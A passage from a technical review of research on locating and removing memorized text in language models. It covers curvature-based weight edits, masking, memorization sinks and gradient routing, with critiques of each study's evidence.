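Suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The coefficients in this table are invented.

| Eigenvalues | Curvature mass | Coefficient in $W$ | Kept at 60%? |
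|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 5 | No |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | No |

The total mass is 20, so the first pair alone reaches 60%. The edit deletes the largest coefficient, 5, because the rule ignores the coefficients. Removing a coefficient $C$ moves the weights by $|C|$, which should raise the loss by about half the pair's mass times $C^2$. This increase is about 24 for the first pair and 50 for the second, so here the rule removes the pair that matters more to the loss.

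*K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent project to reproduce the edit in OLMo-2 1B, proposes multiplying each mass by $C^2$ before sorting. In the example, the new rule would keep only the second pair. The project lists expected results based on the original paper but no measurements of its own, so it is not yet a replication, and it is unknown which rule works better.

### Recitation before and after the edit

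Before editing any weights, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized text uses the flat directions more than other text does. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized passages had 23.1% more activation than other text along the flattest half of the directions, while other text had 26% more along the sharpest tenth. This supports the averaging argument, but the difference is only one of degree because ordinary text also uses the flat half.

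They then tested recall on two kinds of memorized text. For web passages from the training data, with near-duplicates removed, the model had to produce 48 exact tokens after a 64-token prompt. For historical quotations, it had to produce the last 8 tokens. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask to find weights that matter for memorized text but not for other text, and with an edit that uses singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD sorts a matrix's directions by their size in the matrix itself and needs no data.

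| Method | 7B: web text | 7B: quotations | 7B: perplexity | 1B: web text | 1B: quotations | 1B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

The K-FAC edit removed nearly all exact recall of the web passages and most recall of quotations that were not used to design it. It also raised perplexity by 20% in the larger model, which is a large harm to ordinary prediction. The edit resulted in lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet, as Merullo and colleagues advertise, but only in the 7B model.

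Only 8.8% of the larger model's web continuations stayed at least 75% similar to the original text, and the average continuation differed from it by about 70% of its length, so slight errors cannot explain the loss of recall. Some very widely copied texts were exceptions. Given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the edited model wrote "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they", which differs from the book by one word. It also still recited the opening of the United States Constitution.

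BalancedSubnet's results on the two kinds of text are harder to compare, because the quotations require so few tokens. A model that got each token right with probability 0.94 would reproduce about 5% of the web passages and 61% of the quotations, almost exactly the shares that remained after BalancedSubnet. But the mask does seem to impair recall of web text more. In a separate test on long passages, the masked model's output matched for only 4.6 tokens on average, whereas a steady rate of 0.94 would give about 15. Many of its printed continuations of memorized web text just repeat the word "measure", although it continues the *Harry Potter* sentence correctly. The difference in length doesn't complicate the comparison between K-FAC and BalancedSubnet on the quotations, since both were evaluated with the same test.

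It is also unclear whether the web passages used to test BalancedSubnet were the ones used to train its mask. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, says the mask was trained on them. The research paper's appendix describes separate halves for training and testing. If the appendix is right, the mask generalized well to other web text and poorly to quotations.

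The SVD edit complicates the curvature explanation because it did about as well as K-FAC in the 7B model. Its perplexity was slightly lower, and the two edits differed by about seven of the 512 quotations. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1B model's quotations. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a trained matrix may put most of its weight along the input directions that texts use most. Sorting by size would then roughly reproduce the sorting by curvature.

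Merullo and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' test with shifted prompts. The average match after the K-FAC edit rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They stress that this increase is smaller than the one Huang and colleagues saw with gradient ascent, from 19 to 35, but it is proportionally about the same. They don't report a test with reworded prompts. They don't claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

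### Choosing the late layers

The edit in the 7B model covers two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32 layers. Merullo and colleagues found these settings by trying groups of up to three layers in the early, middle and late parts of the model, and keeping between 60% and 90% of the curvature mass. They judged each setting on passages they knew the model had memorized, so the method needs some labels, though it relies on them far less than BalancedSubnet does. They hope a better understanding will make it possible to choose the layers without labels.

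This choice of layers does not necessarily contradict the evidence from GPT-Neo and Pythia that points to low layers. The search selected for settings that reduced recitation and left the rest of the model working, and damage to early layers tends to spread through all the later ones. A late edit could therefore score best in the search even if the low layers identify the passage and hold much of what is specific to it. The edit also left attention unchanged, so it provides no evidence about attention heads.

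### Facts, sums and logic

The edit harmed some abilities much more than others. The 7B model's scores were 95–106% of their original values on logical reasoning and 93–99% on open-book questions, whose prompts include the source text. They fell to 74–86% on closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory, and to 66–74% on mathematics. These ranges come from a selection of benchmarks, and some tests fall outside them. The table gives scores on several individual tests, including the arithmetic one with the largest loss.

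| Test | Original | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Sorting words | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (closed-book) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
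| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

TriviaQA provides the best-controlled comparison because it comes in versions with and without the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt. The edited model kept 95% of its score with the article and 83% without it, so most of the loss is in recalling stored facts rather than in understanding the question or writing the answer.

Removing these directions reduced accuracy most on rare factual relations. Accuracy hardly changed for common ones, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for a company's chief executive. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by frequency using results from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the ranking is only approximate.

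For mathematics, Merullo and colleagues print a problem from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The task is to find how many sheep three cities have together if Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model correctly work out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and both write down 20 + 80 + 160. Their reasoning is word for word the same, but the original model gives the correct sum, 260, and the edited one gives 220. They caution that the two models' answers are not always this similar. The pattern recurs in a harder exam, MMLU-Pro, where the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

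The example of improved logic is less convincing. The task is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false under the usual order of operations. The original model answers "True" and the edited model answers "False". But the edited model groups the terms wrongly and also evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, and the two mistakes cancel out. The Boolean score rises by about 12 questions in 250, so it is better to say that the edit preserved the model's logical ability than that it improved it.

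Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized many individual sums, or it may calculate with precise directions that few other inputs use. Either would produce low average curvature. Comparing sums that are common in the training data with equally difficult sums that are rare would help distinguish them, because a particular sum's frequency should matter only if the model memorized it.

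### Whether other kinds of damage produce the same order

Recitation might fail before logic under almost any damage. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or deleting neurons, and three were standard compression methods. They measured performance on 16 tasks as the damage increased. Within a model, short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order under different random damages, with a median correlation of 0.90, and in much the same order under compression, at 0.875.

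Much of that order resembles the results for OLMo-2. Recall of facts with rare answers failed first. Sums were more fragile with each extra number, in all 20 combinations of model and damage. That would fit a model that can still double 80 but fails to add three numbers. Writing an answer exactly was more fragile than choosing one from a list. Reciting 48 tokens without a mistake is an extreme case of exact writing, so it would probably fail early whether or not it used special directions.

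Removing a whole layer can also damage arithmetic while leaving prose fluent, so this pattern isn't peculiar to flat directions. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tests the removal of one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing certain layers near the middle sharply reduced how often the model's top choice for the next token correctly answered prompts like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?". The quality of the model's text remained largely intact near the layers whose removal made scores on word problems collapse.

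But general fragility can't be the whole explanation, because BalancedSubnet damaged different abilities. It raised perplexity slightly more than K-FAC did, yet the model kept 93% of its score on multi-step arithmetic and 98% on closed-book TriviaQA. It also did badly at word sorting and at judging sentences about sport, which K-FAC hardly affected. This comes close to a double dissociation, since each edit largely spared abilities that the other impaired.

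The contrast has weaknesses. Some of BalancedSubnet's failures may be bursts of nonsense like "measure" rather than the loss of a specific skill. Its reported score on the factual relations is 0.268, against 74.855 for the original model, so either performance collapsed almost completely or the two scores are on different scales. Wang and Bagci tested neither edit, and the shared order did not hold for long answers, including worked solutions to word problems. A better control would be to remove random directions from layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 until perplexity reached 22.84, then compare the losses task by task.

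### What flat directions have in common

Goodfire's evidence does not establish its conclusion that arithmetic uses parts of the model that memorized sequences also use. A direction is flat because few inputs need it, so two tasks can depend on different flat directions. In that case, removing all the flat directions would harm both tasks even if they shared no machinery. BalancedSubnet's results give this possibility some support, since it removed most recitation of web text and left arithmetic largely intact.

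Merullo and colleagues therefore found something better described as a collection of seldom-used parts than as a dedicated store of memorized text. The model also uses the flat directions for rare facts and sums, and to some extent for ordinary text. Still, recall depends more on some of the model's writing machinery than on the rest, since the edit removed most recitation but left most reading and reasoning intact. Some of the removed parts may serve only a single passage, but the method cannot show which ones because it removes them all together.

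Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give training images random wrong labels, which a network can only memorize. Merullo and colleagues mislabeled 10% of a vision transformer's training images in this way. Their edit reduced the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the network then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In OLMo-2, by contrast, perplexity got worse, because the rarely used parts of a language model also contain knowledge that helps it predict text, while memorized wrong labels have no other use.

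Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, followed up with networks small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher information exactly, without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. The last layer showed no such separation at any setting.

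The result also depended on which data they used to measure curvature. In a network trained with wrong labels, they could separate memorization from general ability across all the layers together when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, but not when they included the wrong labels. A sample of OLMo-2's training text presumably contains some boilerplate that the model can recite, so a sample without it might produce a cleaner edit. Similarly, a sample with more arithmetic might protect arithmetic.

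One of their tests conflicts with the assumption that each memory has its own directions. They removed the nine directions that mattered most for a single noise image. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The memorized images evidently shared some machinery that photographs hardly needed. But noise images look much alike, so the shared machinery may only detect noise.

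Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. With enough training, these models memorized the rules in their training data and got worse at new ones. Removing flat directions from the MLP in the second of three blocks recovered about half of the lost ability. Doing the same to any other component made the model worse at both old and new rules. A simplified linear model in the same study suggests why such edits also do harm. If a useful feature is weak enough, its direction mixes with those that hold memorized noise, so selecting directions by curvature cannot remove the noise and keep the feature. Rare facts in a language model could be such weak features. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may change in larger models.

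Goodfire calls its method "not yet mature" and suggests retraining the model after the edit to restore useful abilities such as arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues tried something similar after a much cruder intervention, removing a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers. They trained the reduced model on the original model's own solutions to GSM8K problems. Its score on new problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the layers were removed. OLMo-2 should need less repair, but the same training might also restore memorized passages, so anyone who tries it would need to measure recitation again.

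## Training a model to keep memorized text in separate neurons

Most deletion methods start with a trained model, in which recall and general ability may already share weights. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) examines when memorized text ends up separate from general ability without intervention, and whether a change in training can keep it separate.

### Random strings and natural stories

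The researchers trained a 344-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple, machine-written children's stories. In one version of the data, 100 stories appeared 128 times each among 20,000 stories that appeared once. In the other, they attached a string of random tokens to each of the 100 repeated stories. Repeated sequences made up about 39% of the training data in both versions.

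Ghosal and colleagues then tried to remove the repeated text with two search methods that Chang and colleagues had tested, Hard Concrete and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients raises each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. The team switched off the highest-scoring neurons and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text and on new stories.

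Integrated gradients removed the random strings with little harm to the model. On the natural stories, the same method removed less of the memorized text and did more damage. Hard Concrete worked poorly on both kinds of text, so the clear contrast comes from a single method. An earlier version of the study, *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, states more strongly that memorized sequences do not end up in specific neurons unless they are highly atypical.

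Ghosal and colleagues compared raw increases in loss, which probably makes random strings look more thoroughly forgotten than stories. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can only guess at a random string it has completely forgotten, so its loss is about 10.8 per token. It can still predict a forgotten story as well as any new one, so its loss on that story can't rise above its loss on new stories unless its general ability suffers. It would be fairer to measure how far the loss on each text had moved toward that of a model never trained on it.

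Training on the repeated stories also made the model better at predicting new stories than a model trained without them. Some of the harm from removing the repeated stories after training may therefore be the loss of that benefit, which a developer would also lose by leaving them out of the training data.

### Whether this explains the disagreement about location

If natural text is harder to separate than random material, researchers could disagree about where memorization is located because they studied different kinds of data. Some of the cleanest separations come from image classifiers trained on random labels. When Merullo and colleagues removed memorized wrong labels from a vision transformer, it became more accurate on new images. Huang and colleagues, who found recall entangled with general ability, planted news articles and passages from novels in the training data.

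In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) give another example of separation. They gave 10% of a classifier's training images random wrong labels, then switched off the most important neurons for one image at a time until the prediction changed. Changing the prediction for a mislabelled image took about a third as many neurons as for a correctly labelled one, often only around five. For both kinds of image, these neurons were spread similarly across many layers.

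This small number is weaker evidence of dedicated neurons than it seems. A picture of a cat mislabeled "truck" still looks like a cat, so the rest of the network favors the correct label, and switching off a few neurons may be enough to make the network output it. When a model memorizes a sentence in ordinary English, its general knowledge of grammar and common phrases instead helps it produce most of the memorized words.

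The training measurements fit this difference. Maini and colleagues found that the average gradients from correct and wrong labels pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was learning the wrong labels, with a cosine below −0.75 for most of that period. In the TinyStories experiment, the losses on repeated and new stories fell together. The negative cosine is partly arithmetic, though, because once a network's total gradient is small, the gradients from any two parts that make up its training data must nearly cancel.

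The kind of text can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia from reciting natural text by removing very few weights, with only a small rise in the loss on other passages. Ghosal and colleagues tested only ordinary stories and random strings, but much of what real models memorize falls between the two. A software licence is grammatical English but unlike most prose, and the newsletter forms in the GPT-Neo study contain distinctive words in a standard layout. Replacing 10%, 30% or 60% of the words in each repeated story would show whether memorized text becomes gradually easier to remove as it becomes less natural.

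### A theorem about reusing general features

Ghosal and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training favours entanglement. They consider a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by a matrix $W = W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}$. The network learns many texts that appear once and one that appears repeatedly. Each input has general features and features that identify the particular text. No other text shares the repeated text's identifying features.

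Let $W^{*}$ be the solution with the smallest weights that fits all the other texts, $\Delta$ the correction that the repeated text needs, and $\phi$ its identifying features, scaled to length 1. The network could store the text separately:

$$W_{\text{dis}} = W^{*} + \Delta\,\phi^{\top}$$

Deleting the second term would then remove the memorized text and leave the output for every other text unchanged. (The main text and the appendix each swap the names of the two feature sets once, but the proof makes the meaning clear.)

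The argument uses an earlier theorem by Varre and colleagues, which shows that training such a network in infinitely small steps, from a particular kind of starting point, leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Separate storage adds $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to that sum. If the network could instead spread the correction evenly over $r$ directions it already uses and one new one, it would add only $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(r+1)$, plus a term that is small if the weights in $W^{*}$ are small, as the proof assumes. Spreading the correction gives a smaller sum, so training does not arrive at $W_{\text{dis}}$.

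Even when one feature identifies a repeated text, training can store only part of the memorized correction in that feature's weight. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of three features. An ordinary text has the features (1, 0, 0) and a target output of 1, while the repeated text has the features (1, 1, 1) and a target of 3. Only the third feature identifies the repeated text. Fitting the ordinary text requires a first weight of 1, so the other two weights must supply a correction of 2 for the repeated text. Storing the whole correction in the third weight gives the weights (1, 0, 2), whose squares sum to 5. Splitting it equally gives (1, 1, 1), whose squares sum to 3, and training leads to this solution because the sum is smaller. Deleting the third weight then removes only half of the correction.

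The first weight did not move because the network still had to fit the ordinary text. Similarly, a larger linear network that fits all the other texts exactly can't change its response to any feature direction that $W^{*}$ uses. The proof assumes a solution that changes the response to those directions and still fits everything, but it does not show that one exists. The example supports the weaker claim that memorized text can be stored partly in general features that the rest of the training data does not constrain. A transformer is not linear and does not fit its training data exactly, so the theorem at most suggests what happens in a language model.

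### Routing gradients into set-aside neurons

If ordinary training doesn't keep memorized text in separate neurons, a developer can try to change the training so that it does. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They block some gradients depending on the text, so that each kind of text changes only certain weights. All the weights still contribute to the model's predictions. After training, the developer deletes the weights that learned from the unwanted text.

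In their largest test, they routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on texts about hazardous biology, but by even more, 1.939, on ordinary web text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text, and retrained it on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge came back. After that, the loss was still 0.182 higher than originally on biology but only 0.032 higher on web text. So the method had localized some of the knowledge, but the model needed more training to repair the damage from the deletion.

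Ghosal and colleagues tried a similar design on the repeated stories. They divided the neurons of each MLP into memorization neurons and general neurons. Repeated stories could update only the memorization neurons, and all other stories could update only the general neurons.

The model predicted new stories much worse than a normally trained one, even before the researchers removed any neurons. One likely reason is that the general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories, which contain ordinary grammar and vocabulary as well as passages to memorize. Removing the memorization neurons made the predictions worse still, and this extra damage grew as training went on.

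The second failure occurs even though the general neurons never trained on the repeated text. Both groups are active whenever the model makes a prediction, so the general neurons learn to adjust their output to what the memorization neurons contribute. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary story is 1, and the memorization neurons contribute 0.3. The general neurons then learn to supply the remaining 0.7. When the developer deletes the memorization neurons, the output falls to 0.7, although the model learned this story only with its general neurons.

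Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and analyse it in another simplified linear model. They compare the model after deletion with one that never trained on the memorized text. If $N$ training steps have passed since the memorization neurons last changed, the two models' outputs for an input $x$ differ by at least

$$N\gamma(1-\gamma)^{N}c^{2}\,\lVert x\rVert$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the smallest similarity between any two texts. They read this as showing that the dependence increases with training, as it did in their experiment. But the expression peaks at about $1/\gamma$ steps and then shrinks toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the peak comes after about 100 steps. The real difference could keep growing, since this is only a lower limit, but the proof does not show that it does.

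### How memorization sinks work

A method for avoiding both failures came from image classifiers. Maini and colleagues had kept most of a network's neurons active for every image and switched on a few others only for particular images. The network memorized wrong labels mainly in these extra neurons. With them switched off, the share of wrong labels it reproduced fell from 100% to 0.1% on handwritten digits, and from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Switching them off had only a minor effect on correctly labelled training images, and the ones the network then got wrong were atypical or ambiguous.

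Ghosal and colleagues adapted the idea to text. They call the extra neurons memorization sinks, and the method has five steps:

1. Give every document an identifier. In the larger experiments, this is a hash, a number computed from all the document's tokens, so identical documents get the same one.
2. Divide the neurons in every MLP into general neurons and sinks. In the TinyStories experiment, 70% were general.
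3. Use the identifier to choose which sinks are active for the document. The choice looks random, but it is the same whenever the document appears. In the TinyStories experiment, each document used 30% of the sinks.
4. Train the model in the usual way, updating the general neurons and the active sinks together.
5. Switch off all the sinks before using the model.

General neurons can now learn from every document, which addresses the first failure. They also have to work with constantly changing sets of sinks, so they are less likely to depend on any particular one.

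Documents share sinks, because there are far fewer sinks than documents. Each MLP in the TinyStories model has 4,096 neurons, of which about 1,229 are sinks, and each document activates about 369 of them. Any two unrelated documents share about 111 active sinks. Other text can therefore still overwrite a memorized story in the sinks, but less often than in the general neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues expect this difference in overwriting to move memorized text into the sinks. In simplified form, the memory of a text that builds up in a group of neurons after $k$ appearances in $N$ training steps is roughly

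$$M \approx k\,a - q\,(N-k)\,b$$

Here $a$ is the amount each appearance adds, $b$ is the amount another document removes if it uses the same neurons, and $q$ is the share of other documents that use them. The share $q$ is 1 for general neurons and was 0.3 for sinks.

Suppose each appearance of a story adds 10 units of memory to both the general neurons and the sinks, and each of the 1,000 documents between appearances removes 0.01 units from the neurons it uses. The general neurons lose all 10 units before the story appears again, while the sinks lose only 3 and so accumulate 7 units per appearance. As the sinks get better at predicting the story, the remaining loss shrinks, so training does less to store the story in the general neurons.

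The account matches the overwriting of recited text that Eichin and colleagues measured in Pythia. Ghosal and colleagues also tested it by training on data in which one story appeared every 40 steps. Under standard training, the loss on the story repeatedly rose sharply between appearances and then fell. With sinks, the loss stayed lower and fluctuated less later in training.

The mathematical version assumes that no other text calls for the same next token as the memorized text, which is clearly false of natural language. Many documents have "much" after "thank you very", so the general neurons will learn that continuation, which does no harm. The sinks need to capture only the part of a passage that the model can't learn from other text.

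### What the sinks removed

In the TinyStories experiment, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model, and better than one that never saw the repeated stories. It therefore kept the general benefit of the repetition. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so the sinks did not hold all of the memory. The rest could be in the general neurons or in the attention layers, which have no sinks.

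With the sinks off, the loss on the repeated stories also began to rise late in training. This suggests that the general neurons learned some of the text at first and lost it later, as the overwriting account predicts.

Ghosal and colleagues next trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on one and two billion tokens respectively. The data was mostly general web text, plus 5,000 TinyStories documents that appeared repeatedly. After standard training, the loss on these documents was about 200 times lower than on new stories. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of that gap at both sizes. With the sinks off, the models predicted new stories about as well as models given standard training with repetition, and at least as well as models that saw each story only once.

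Closing half the gap can greatly reduce word-for-word recall. If the loss on new stories were 2, standard training would lower the loss on repeated stories to 0.01, or a typical probability of 0.99 per token. Closing half the gap would raise that loss to about 1 and lower the typical probability to about 0.37. The model would then rarely reproduce a long passage exactly if its errors were evenly spread, but it would still predict repeated stories much better than new ones. It might also recite a few stories perfectly despite the higher average loss. Ghosal and colleagues report only the loss, so the number of extractable stories is unknown.

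The study's project page, also titled *Memorization Sinks* (2025), lists Wikipedia articles as the repeated text in these larger experiments, while the paper lists TinyStories. The difference affects how far the result extends, because TinyStories consists of children's stories, which use a small vocabulary and stand out from general web text. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was also trained on little more than one token per parameter, compared with about 300 for Pythia-1B, so its general neurons had much less time to learn or lose repeated text.

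Still, these results are evidence that a language model can memorize natural text without entangling it with general ability. The models learned general skills from the repeated stories and stored much of the exact wording in separate neurons. The architecture allows this separation, though standard training apparently doesn't produce it. Among the small models that Ghosal and colleagues compared, the larger ones separated memorized text from general skills with less harm to general prediction.

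### Matching the identifiers

The method depends on every copy of a passage activating the same sinks. To test how much inconsistency it tolerates, Ghosal and colleagues randomly changed a repeated story's identifier in some copies. The sinks still captured the memorized text when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but they worked much less well at 50%. They also failed when each document used 70% of the sinks instead of 30%, probably because other documents overwrote the sinks too often.

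Real training data would be a harder test than 10% noise. A document's hash changes completely if a single token changes, so two near-identical documents activate different sinks. A passage inside a longer document has no identifier of its own, so the song lyrics that Jha and colleagues found scattered across many documents would come with a different hash in each one. The general neurons would be the only MLP neurons active for all those documents, so they would probably learn the song.

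Memorization sinks are therefore best suited to exact copies of whole documents. A developer could also delete the duplicates, but sinks still let the model learn general skills from the repeated text. They are less suited to psalms, licences and popular quotations, which appear inside many different documents and make up much of what models reproduce verbatim.

The experiments also removed all the sinks at once. The project page lists removing a single chosen passage as future work. This would be difficult with the current design, because each story uses 369 sinks per layer, and those sinks also hold parts of many other texts. Ghosal and colleagues say that someone still needs to test whether text can be extracted from the edited model. That test matters because altered prompts have recovered memorized text that other deletion methods had only suppressed.

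### Set-aside weights for whole topics

Later work has improved gradient routing for removing topics, which are easier to label than passages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses the dependence on set-aside weights by switching them off when the model trains on text it should keep, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text on the unwanted topic passes through the whole network but updates only the set-aside weights. Text without a clear label updates all the weights as usual.

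They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. General learning needed about 6% more computation. The removed knowledge was hard to restore. The model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology to regain its normal performance, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. A model trained from the start without articles on biology and related subjects needed just as many, which suggests that little of the knowledge remained in the other weights.

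In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) made the separation less strict. They added a small MLP module for each topic but let the core of the model also learn from some of the topic's text. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, the core learned from half of the batches of topic text. They also switched on random modules during some general training, so that the core would work with or without them. Both changes address the failures that Ghosal and colleagues had found. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the method's results tracked those of leaving topics out of the training data.

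*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. These studies remove topics and behaviours, so they don't show whether the same designs would stop word-for-word recall at that scale.

One result from topic removal could help with near-copies. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the unwanted topic still mainly updated the set-aside weights. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and suggest that once some weights can predict a kind of text, the model uses them for similar text too, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

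Memorization sinks probably benefit much less from absorption, because a near-copy with a different hash activates only about 30% of the sinks that learned the original. Giving near-copies the same identifier would let them share all their sinks, but a developer would first have to find the copies in the training data.
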